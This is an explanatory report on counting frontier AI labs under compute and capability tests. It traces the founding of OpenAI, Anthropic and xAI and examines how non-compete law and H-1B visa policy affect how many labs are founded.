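# How many companies can build frontier AI, and how government action changes the number

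## What a frontier lab is and how the number is counted

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains artificial-intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, the AI arm of Google. A larger and less settled group consists of Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and start-ups that have raised money to join but have yet to train a competitive model. The total number of these companies affects prices, how hard they race one another and how many firms a regulator has to watch. Governments affect that number, sometimes on purpose, through export controls, public money, merger law and safety rules.

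Discussions of the number often confuse three events. Founding is the creation of an organisation that intends to train its own advanced models. Entry is when that organisation first meets a stated test for a frontier lab, which may never happen even if it raises a billion dollars. Exit is when it stops meeting the test, because it has fallen behind, closed, merged or lost its staff, and this can happen within a year of entry.

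### What it takes to train a frontier model

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, computers feed the model text in word fragments called tokens and adjust the parameters a little at a time, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The total arithmetic is the model's training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is:

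training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 38 followed by 24 zeros. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, lists the same figure.

Computation on that scale needs specialised chips. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a long training run. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the cost of the most advanced models, as of 2025, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about half of it for chips. That figure includes the cluster's cost only in proportion to the share of its life used to train the model. A company that buys its own cluster pays for all of it up front,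 and according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the largest clusters then under construction cost on the order of $10 billion each.

The final training run is only part of a lab's costs, since the lab also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

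The costs of data and people are harder to estimate. Much of the text comes from the public web, and labs add computer code, licensed archives and examples that they pay experts to write. Researchers who have run large training jobs know which choices waste months. Companies publish little of that knowledge, so a new lab mostly acquires it by hiring those researchers. A lab does nearly all of this spending before it has a competitive model to sell, and this fixed cost of entry explains why few of the many labs founded reach the frontier.

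### Three tests for a frontier lab

The simplest test is an absolute compute threshold, which counts a lab as frontier if it has trained a model with more than a set amount of compute. The two usual thresholds come from regulation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the EU's AI Act for 10²⁵ FLOP and the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that the government has since dropped, for 10²⁶. A fixed threshold is easy to state but quickly becomes outdated. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model above 10²⁵. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 such models from 12 developers.

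The threshold in a relative test changes as the field advances. One version, from 2023, counts a lab as leading if, in the last two years, it has carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) of the largest run ever at that time. A lab that stops training therefore drops off the list after two years. The factor of 100 is generous compared with the factor of ten that Epoch AI uses when it counts models near the largest training run. By Epoch AI's measure, the historical median is three such models a year.

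Both of those tests measure a lab's inputs, while a capability test measures how well its models perform. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into one scale. Epoch AI fixes the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points is roughly half a year of progress. The table below uses a band of seven points, though there is no agreed rule for how close to the best score a lab must come.

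The table applies the three tests to 15 organisations. The compute columns stop at December 2025 because Epoch AI gives no compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The developers of these models do not disclose their parameters. Meta's compute figure is Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, made while the model was still in training. The last two columns give the distance in ECI points between each organisation's best model and the best model overall. A dash means there is no score to compare.

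| Organisation | Largest run with an estimate, to end of 2025 (FLOP) | 10²⁵ or more | 10²⁶ or more | Within 100× of the largest run, 2024–25 | ECI gap, Dec 2025 | ECI gap, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic (US) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes | yes | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Google (US) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | yes | unknown | yes | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta (US) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes | – | 6.7 |
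| xAI (US) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes | yes | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| Nvidia (US) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes | – | – |
| Inflection (US) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes | – | – |
| Alibaba (China) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (China) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | no | no | borderline | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | no | no | yes | 8.1 | 11.6 |
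| ByteDance (China) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes | – | – |
| Huawei (China) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes | – | – |
| Mistral (France) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes | – | – |
| Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes | – | – |
| **Number that pass** | | **13** | **2** | **14 or 15** | **3** (within 7 points) | **4** (within 7 points) |

The count of frontier labs therefore ranges from two to fifteen, using one list of companies and data largely from one institute.

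The strictest column gives the oddest result, because it includes xAI and Anthropic but not OpenAI, whose models had the highest score on both dates. Anthropic's inclusion is uncertain, since Epoch AI labels the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure is between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI gives no number for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and says only that the run probably exceeded 10²⁵.

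A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is hard to apply because several developers are close to it. Inflection, Huawei and Aramco are all within about 10%. DeepSeek came closer still in April 2026 with V4 Pro, which Epoch AI puts at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the threshold, and no estimate of this kind is accurate to 3%. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but that could be above it.

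Under the relative test, a developer can pass with one model and fail with a later one that used more compute, because the threshold rises with the largest training run. DeepSeek-V3 passed easily in December 2024 with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the largest run with a compute estimate was 5 × 10²⁵. A year later, DeepSeek-V3.2 used more compute but would have failed, because xAI's Grok 4 had raised the maximum to 5 × 10²⁶. DeepSeek stays on the list because of V3. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, at 4.2 × 10²⁴, falls just short of a hundredth of Grok 4's compute but would exceed a hundredth of the compute used for xAI's previous model, Grok 3. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, so Moonshot could pass or fail.

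Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. On these estimates, Grok 4 used over a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 but scored less than half a point higher on the ECI. A regulator who wants to know about a lab's resources should probably still look at compute. But the capability test seems better for judging who can build a competitive model, and it still works for 2026.

The measure also has weaknesses. Epoch AI concedes that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, and that a specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. Some organisations are missing because a model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. The uncertainty ranges around the leading scores are about ten points wide, and scores change between editions as new benchmarks are added. GPT-5.2, for example, has scored 152, 154 and 155 in successive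 versions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the institute changed the statistical method altogether in November 2026, partly to allow direct comparisons between models. A gap of one or two points therefore doesn't show which model is better, and it is unsafe to compare labs using scores from different editions.

The width of the band matters as much. Widening it from seven points to ten raises the number of labs in December 2025 from three to seven: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The ten-point band also includes seven labs in June 2026, with Meta and Zhipu replacing xAI and DeepSeek.

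### Who holds the lead, and where

A far narrower measure counts only the companies that have held the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023. Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for as long; the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024. From then until mid-2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

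That count is of models, and a company often beats its own record, as OpenAI did when it followed o1-mini in September 2024 with o1 in December. Google DeepMind took the record from OpenAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 and lost it 16 days later to OpenAI's o3. Google led again in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about three weeks later. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that beat the old record, with scores of 155.6 and 155.9 points. Globaia, a secondary source that draws on Epoch's data, counts 12 handovers between labs since GPT-4. That figure is plausible, because Epoch's tables show at least six by the end of 2025.

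Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the record in the tables to June 2026. xAI came closest to being a fourth. In one edition of Epoch AI's table, its Grok 4 scores slightly higher than OpenAI's o3, at 147.4 against 146.8, and in a later edition the two tie. The newest leaders are Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped the index in November 2026.

GPT-5.2 shows how far a lab would fall behind if it released nothing for a year. The model ranked second of 151 when it was released in December 2025. Epoch AI's later page for the model, *GPT-5.2*, ranks it 44th of 242, with 155 points against a best score of 173. Many of the models above it come from the same few labs, so the drop doesn't measure how many companies overtook OpenAI.

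Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that has ranged from four to 14 months. The looser test of training compute includes more countries. Of the 13 organisations above 10²⁵ FLOP, seven are American, four Chinese, one French and one Saudi. A company can pass this test and still score well below the leading models. Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about 12 points below o3, released a month earlier.

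As of June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta qualify as frontier labs on the seven-point test. Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek trail by eight to 12 points, and xAI is further behind, despite having the largest recorded run in the table. Epoch AI still groups xAI with the four that qualify as the best-resourced frontier developers. Together, those five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chips therefore exist outside the leading labs, and a newcomer would have more trouble paying for them and using them well than finding them.

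### What forecasters expected in 2023

Forecasters have tried to predict the number of frontier labs, and their experience shows how much the count depends on the definition. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2023. By November 2025, 67 forecasters had put the number at six. The range around that estimate was 4.6 to 8.1, as shown alongside a companion question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (Metaculus, 2023). A parallel market on Manifold, where people bet play money, stood at 6.5 that December.

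In Manifold's copy of the companion question, the starting list of frontier labs, as of 28 April 2023, was OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join the list with about ten times more training compute. The criterion was evidently compute relative to the leaders, with a cutoff much tighter than a factor of 100.

Both halves of the list turned out to be partly wrong. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. None was Microsoft's own, although Epoch had searched Microsoft's releases exhaustively, and Meta was the only one of the four candidates for promotion with a model among the 33. xAI, which trained the largest model, is on neither half of the list because Musk did not announce the company until July 2023. The forecasters' total may still have been about right, even though half the names they started from were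 wrong.

Metaculus has resolved two related questions. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved yes in September 2023, and *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved yes in May 2024. No Chinese model has ever led the ECI, so someone who reads "frontier lab" as "lab with the best model" would have answered no to both, and someone who reads it as "lab with enough compute" would have answered yes. The main question had a resolution date of 31 December 2025, but no published resolution has surfaced. For that date, the table's answers are three on the seven-point capability test, seven on the ten-point test and 13 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

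### The accounting

Whatever the test, the number of labs changes by simple bookkeeping:

labs next year = labs now + entries − exits

entries = foundings × the share that reach the frontier

Headlines about new labs are a poor guide to the number at the frontier because they report only the labs being founded. Suppose that investors back 30 new labs in a year and one in 15 eventually reaches the frontier. Two labs enter, and if two existing labs fall behind in the meantime, the total does not change. If a subsidy doubles the number of new labs to 60 but the extra ones cannot afford a large training run, the share that reaches the frontier falls to one in 30, and still only two enter.

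The second line needs two qualifications. Entry takes time, so this year's entrants were founded in earlier years. xAI, for example, was founded in 2023 and released its first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. Established companies can also enter, as both entrants did between December 2025 and June 2026, when the sum on the ten-point test was 7 + 2 − 2 = 7. Zhipu caught up, and Meta, whose newest models in December were still the Llama 4 family from April, returned with Muse Spark. xAI and DeepSeek dropped out without closing, merging or getting worse. Their best scores rose by about two and three points over the six months, while the top score rose by more than six.

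Different government actions affect different terms of the sum. Public money and contracts can increase the number of foundings or help more new labs survive to their first large model. Export controls on chips lower the share of labs that reach that stage in the targeted countries. A licensing rule may do the same at home if its costs burden new labs more than established ones. Merger law affects exits because it determines whether a larger lab can absorb a struggling one. Governments have so far had the least direct influence on foundings, because the labs that got furthest were started by researchers who left existing ones.

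## OpenAI and Anthropic: labs founded by people who left other labs

Two of the three companies that have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began when researchers left an established lab or turned down a job at one. OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google and recruited a Google scientist to run its research. Five years later, at least eleven OpenAI employees left and started Anthropic. Both moves depended on the researchers' legal right to change employers, and several of the people involved had come to the United States from abroad.

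### OpenAI, 2015

By 2015 Google employed many of the best-known researchers in deep learning, the technique behind today's models, and had bought the London lab DeepMind the year before. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he thought nobody could stop the development of AI and it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. He proposed a small research group under a non-profit, according to the emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

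Musk gave a similar reason in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against Altman. He said that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and nothing counterbalanced it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), he also traced OpenAI's founding to a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page. He said Page had criticised him for putting humanity's survival above AI's.

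The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them before they fell out, but the emails are still partly sales pitches. Altman was courting a wealthy donor, and the founders needed a mission that would attract people whom Google could pay more. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. A few weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that sharing all their research was the right short-term strategy for recruitment, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

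OpenAI (2015) named nine founding staff in its launch statement of 11 December 2015. Sutskever was a former Google research scientist (Fortune, 2015), and Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Several others were young researchers whom larger labs were trying to hire. Brockman's notes from February 2016 record that DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 a year, and that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million. OpenAI's first offers were $175,000. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to the whole team. The next day OpenAI raised each founding salary by $100,000 and asked the staff to promise to ignore other offers.

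Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion so that the lab would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. The launch statement gave the $1 billion figure. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI (2024). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. The non-profit therefore raised roughly an eighth of the sum it had announced.

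That was enough for a research group, and the founders did not yet think they needed more. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that the field lacked key ideas and that large clusters of chips were worth having but less important. In early 2017 the founders estimated how much compute a human-level system might require and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise in donations.

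OpenAI's founders agreed to set up a for-profit company but not on who would run it. By OpenAI's account, Musk asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and he withheld his funding during the talks. He then proposed a merger with his car company Tesla, and left in February 2018. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified that Musk told a staff meeting he was leaving because Tesla would be competing for the same engineers and OpenAI was not gaining on DeepMind fast enough, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. Musk started xAI four years later. His lawsuit over the for-profit change failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, so the verdict did not settle which side was right about the founding bargain.

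In 2020, about four and a half years after its founding, OpenAI published GPT-3, the largest language model described up to that time. It took OpenAI seven years and three months to meet the stricter test of training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which it did with GPT-4.

### Anthropic, 2021

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016 and later led the GPT-3 project. He was vice-president of research when he left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, the vice-president of safety and policy, left too, and at least nine colleagues joined them, as AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021.

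Anthropic's founders have explained their departure from OpenAI in different ways. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that, after working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI came to believe that models would keep improving with more compute, but that scale alone would not give them good values, so safety needed separate work. In later interviews he has put more weight on trust. According to The Decoder, he said that he left because he no longer believed in the leadership's sincerity, and that the people at the top made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases. Business Today (2026) reported that by June 2026 he was asking why anyone would argue with someone whose vision they did not share and whom they did not trust. Daniela Amodei told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the group had been running towards something rather than away.

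According to a Wall Street Journal feature republished by To Vima, safety was one cause of the split, but the founders were also in conflict with colleagues over power and credit. A timeline in The Decoder reports that Amodei lost trust in some of OpenAI's leaders in 2017 and 2018, disputed control of the language-model projects in 2018 and 2019, and repeatedly felt sidelined after that. These accounts are compatible, since a researcher who thinks his managers are careless will also want more control over what they release. But the founders gave all of their own accounts after starting Anthropic, which sells itself as the safer alternative to OpenAI, so they have a commercial reason to stress safety.

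Anthropic had no product when it raised $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on the risks of AI, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google (Anthropic, 2021). In 2022 the company raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year. By September 2023 it had raised billions from Google, Amazon and Salesforce.

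Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, and a month later a list on Metaculus included the company among frontier labs. Claude 3 Opus took the top score from GPT-4 a little over three years after Anthropic's founding, less than half the time OpenAI had needed to get there.

### How a departure becomes a lab

A researcher who leaves a lab can take experience but not code or model weights, which trade-secret law protects. Anthropic's funding announcement lists the team's earlier work, which included GPT-3 and research on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute. OpenAI had published papers on both subjects, but much of the practical knowledge left with the staff. The difference in speed fits this explanation, because Anthropic's founders already knew what to build, while OpenAI had spent its first years finding out. Money was also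 much easier to raise after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which probably explains part of the difference.

High pay, shares in the company and more chips than they could get elsewhere usually give knowledgeable staff good reasons to stay. A dispute over safety or control can outweigh those reasons for several people at once, because colleagues who agree with one another tend to fall out with management together. Their joint departure is a better start for a new lab than ordinary job-hopping, because training a large model takes more than one researcher, and a group that has already built one together can divide up the work from the first day.

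Founders who have left another lab give investors a track record to judge. Investors could not value Anthropic by its revenue in 2021, but they could see that its founders had made GPT-3. The earliest money came largely from people who shared the founders' worries. Far larger sums came later from companies such as Google and Amazon, which sell computing power and wanted a strong customer that was not tied to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Google thus helped fund an offshoot of OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had set up to oppose Google.

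A spin-off that reaches the frontier increases the number of frontier labs only if its parent survives there. OpenAI lost the leader of the GPT-3 project but released GPT-4 a little over two years later, so Anthropic's arrival added one lab. A smaller company may not recover from such departures, as Inflection did not after Microsoft hired most of its staff. OpenAI has continued to lose senior people to new companies, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, but neither had reached the frontier by the measures available for June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic show that a spin-off can reach the frontier, but not how often this happens, because failed spin-offs get far less attention.

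### Did worries about safety create more labs?

Both histories suggest that people who feared an AI race added competitors to it. The case is strong for OpenAI, whose founders wrote down their fear of Google's dominance before they had a company to justify. It is weaker for Anthropic, whose founders might have left OpenAI over power and credit alone, although they would then have had more trouble persuading Tallinn and Moskovitz to fund the company.

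The opposing view is that new labs would have appeared anyway, and the origins of many other labs support it. Of the 13 organisations above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2025, seven were established companies, such as Alibaba, Huawei and the oil company Aramco, that did not begin with a dispute over AI safety. Staff have also left labs for other reasons. Mistral's founders left DeepMind and Meta in 2023 to build open models in Europe. However, safety looks far more important among the three companies that have held the top score, since it was a stated reason for founding two of them.

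The 13 companies are also poor evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. All the others crossed the threshold after GPT-4, when OpenAI had already shown that large language models worked and that the public would pay for them. Some were copying a success that might have come much later without OpenAI.

People disagree about how much OpenAI sped up AI progress partly because they disagree about what was scarce in the 2010s. If it was computing power, then cheaper and faster chips would have led somebody to large language models at about the same time even without OpenAI, just as several inventors arrived at the telephone almost together. But training a frontier model is closer to a large engineering project than to an invention by one person. It needs talent, money and determined leaders in the same place, and in 2015 few people with access to all three took human-level AI seriously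 as a goal. If such people were scarce, OpenAI's absence could have delayed the field by years.

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Facebook was offering young researchers seven-figure pay before OpenAI had hired its first staff, so the knowledge and money existed outside OpenAI. Yet neither company was the first to build a model like GPT-3 or release a product like ChatGPT. Safety worries probably affected when the leading labs appeared and who ran them more than they affected how many companies would eventually train large models.

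### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars a worker from joining or starting a competitor for a fixed time after leaving an employer, often a year or two. Courts in most US states enforce non-competes they consider reasonable, but California's courts do not. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with an exception for people who sell a company. The rule dates from 1872, and in January 2024 the state extended it to agreements that workers had signed elsewhere.

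OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have their head offices nearby. California does not enforce employee non-competes, so OpenAI could not have used one to stop the Amodeis from starting a rival. An enforceable one-year non-compete would have delayed them through 2021 and shortened their head start. British courts enforce reasonable non-competes, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain on paid leave for up to a year.

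The best-known evidence on the effects of non-competes comes from Michigan. The state had banned them for decades until 1985, when legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a new antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors as they changed employers. To account for national trends in job-changing, it compared the change in Michigan with the change over the same years in states that still did not enforce non-competes. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states. It fell more sharply for inventors with skills specific to one firm or a narrow technical field, and many AI researchers fit this description.

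Nobody seems to have intended the change, so Michigan's legislators were probably not responding to a trend in the job market. That makes the result more convincing than a comparison of California with other states, which differ from it in many ways besides contract law. But the study measured job moves by inventors in a state dominated by carmakers, and most people who change jobs do not start a company.

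*Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) examined 5.5 million new firms across states with stricter and looser enforcement of noncompete agreements. Stricter states had fewer firms whose founders had left an employer in the same industry. The spin-offs in those states were larger and more likely to survive their first years, perhaps because only the strongest founders were willing to take the legal risk. If so, enforcement mostly removes weak entrants, and it would reduce the number of labs that could reach the frontier by less than it reduces the number founded.

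Employers defend non-competes by arguing that they will not invest in research or training if staff can take the results to a rival. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) found some support for this, using LinkedIn profiles to track workers as states changed how strictly they enforced the agreements. Where enforcement became stricter, fewer employees left and fewer new firms formed, but existing firms in knowledge-intensive industries invested more.

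California's rule therefore very likely raises the number of AI labs founded. The evidence is strong for job mobility, fairly good for new firms in general, and only anecdotal for frontier labs. The rule's effect on how many labs stay at the frontier is less certain, because it also makes it easier for large companies to hire away a small lab's staff.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, adopted a rule that would have banned nearly all new non-competes nationwide. It estimated that the ban would add more than 8,500 new businesses a year, an increase of 2.7%. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect, ruling that the agency had exceeded its authority. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and returned to challenging individual employers. The rule would have increased the number of labs,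 but probably not by much, because most of the leading American labs are in California, which already had the same protection. It would mainly have made it easier for researchers in other states to leave their employers.

### Immigration

At least four of OpenAI's nine founding staff grew up outside the United States: Sutskever, Zaremba, Andrej Karpathy and Durk Kingma. So did Musk. *AI and Immigrants* (2023), published by the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours more immigration, found that 28 of the 43 US companies (65%) on Forbes magazine's list of the 50 most promising AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. In 18 companies, a founder had first come to the United States as a student. These figures show how much the industry relies on immigrants, but not how many companies it would lose under stricter immigration rules. Some would have had other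 founders, and most of the companies on the list were not trying to build frontier models.

The main work visa for foreign researchers is the H-1B, which an employer must sponsor. New visas for most companies are capped at about 85,000 a year in total, and the government holds a lottery when applications exceed the cap. The visa also makes it harder to leave an employer, because a worker who quits generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, obtain a different status or go home. For a researcher who wants to start a company, that deadline can be as much of an obstacle as a non-compete, and California's employment law offers no protection against it.

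Because the H-1B lottery is random, it allows a cleaner test than most immigration data. *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2022) compared start-ups that had all applied for H-1B workers. Those that won more visas were more likely to raise further funding and to go public. This is good evidence that visas help young companies survive, though not specifically that they help AI labs reach the frontier.

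On 19 September 2025, President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000. According to Gulf News' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, the fee generally did not apply to foreign students already in the country or to standard renewals. It therefore mainly affected recruitment from overseas, and had much less effect on people who first come as students, as many immigrant founders do.

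Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is legal. A judge in Washington, D.C., upheld it in December 2025. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged it. He found that the fee was in effect a tax, and that the president's power to restrict entry did not allow him to impose one. An appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling, according to The National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). Trump nevertheless extended the fee in September for another year. A California judge also issued an order against it on 30 September, and National Herald's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* lists appeals pending in three circuits.

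The government could not enforce the $100,000 H-1B fee as of October 2026. It had begun approving some petitions without payment, according to a law firm cited in Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*. It has also proposed replacing the fee with one of $103,265 for new visas under the annual cap, which would also apply to applicants already in the country, including students. Pabian Law (2026) still described the new fee as a proposal on 13 November.

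Where it applies, a fee of this size reduces the number of labs, but probably only slightly. Ten hires from abroad would cost a lab $1 million. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's first funding round, but a fifth of the funding of a start-up that has raised $5 million. The fee is a heavier burden on very young companies than on labs that can already afford a large training run. Large companies can also employ staff in foreign offices, and Alphabet, Google's parent, has moved to expand in India.

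There is little evidence of how the fee has affected AI labs. The White House claims that consular requests fell by nearly 97% and that registrations from the largest IT outsourcing firms fell by 92%, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year*. But outsourcing firms hire a different kind of worker from AI labs, and other rules changed in the same period. A December 2025 rule, for example, gives higher-paid applicants better odds in the H-1B lottery. This may help AI labs, which pay well, at the expense of other employers.

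Restrictions on students could matter more in the long run because they affect the supply of future founders. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that would have admitted foreign students for at most four years before they had to apply for an extension. Many doctorates take longer than that. The rule would also have limited changes of field and further degrees at the same level. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down on 16 November, according to The National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*, so students can still stay for as long as their course lasts. The rule would probably have reduced the number of labs founded, but only after several years, and no study directly estimates by how many.

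## xAI: what it costs to enter

xAI's founders also came from other labs, but the company reached the frontier mainly by spending faster than any newcomer before it. Elon Musk announced it in July 2023 with eleven co-founders, most of them from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Nineteen months later, xAI released Grok 3, its first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI had needed seven years and three months to pass a tenth of that. xAI could copy methods that others had spent years finding, so what it mostly lacked was chips, buildings and power.

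### From Grok-1 to SpaceX

The table covers xAI from its first model to mid-2026. The money column is a running total of the investment and loans that xAI announced or reported to regulators. xAI itself reported the two scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes.

| Date | Model | Money raised so far | Chips or power | Distance from the best models |
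|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Grok-1 | $0.1bn | not disclosed | 13 points below GPT-4 on MMLU |
| Aug 2024 | Grok-2 | $6bn | not disclosed | 1 point below GPT-4o on MMLU |
| Feb 2025 | Grok 3 | $12bn | Colossus, at first 100,000 H100s and about 150 MW | first on Chatbot Arena |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | $22bn | about 230,000 chips | level with OpenAI's o3 on the ECI |
| Dec 2025 | best model to date | $22bn | equivalent of 615,000 H100s | 7.6 ECI points |
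| Jun 2026 | best model to date | $42bn, then SpaceX's own funds | about 1.0 GW | 12.4 ECI points |

xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus, a data centre in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, xAI brought the first cluster there online in 122 days and the first cluster of a second site, Colossus II, in 91. The prospectus gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data centre. That comparison flatters xAI, because its times cover only the first cluster at each site and it saved months in Memphis by reusing a building. Even so, xAI had a large cluster running long before a conventional project would have finished.

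Grok 4 matched the best models in July 2025, but xAI then fell behind while it was still adding chips. One likely reason is that its rivals had more of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, nearly three times xAI's total. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta probably had more than xAI too. xAI had carried out the largest training run on record with this smaller fleet, which must have left it fewer chips for experiments. At least six of the eleven co-founders had also left by February 2026.

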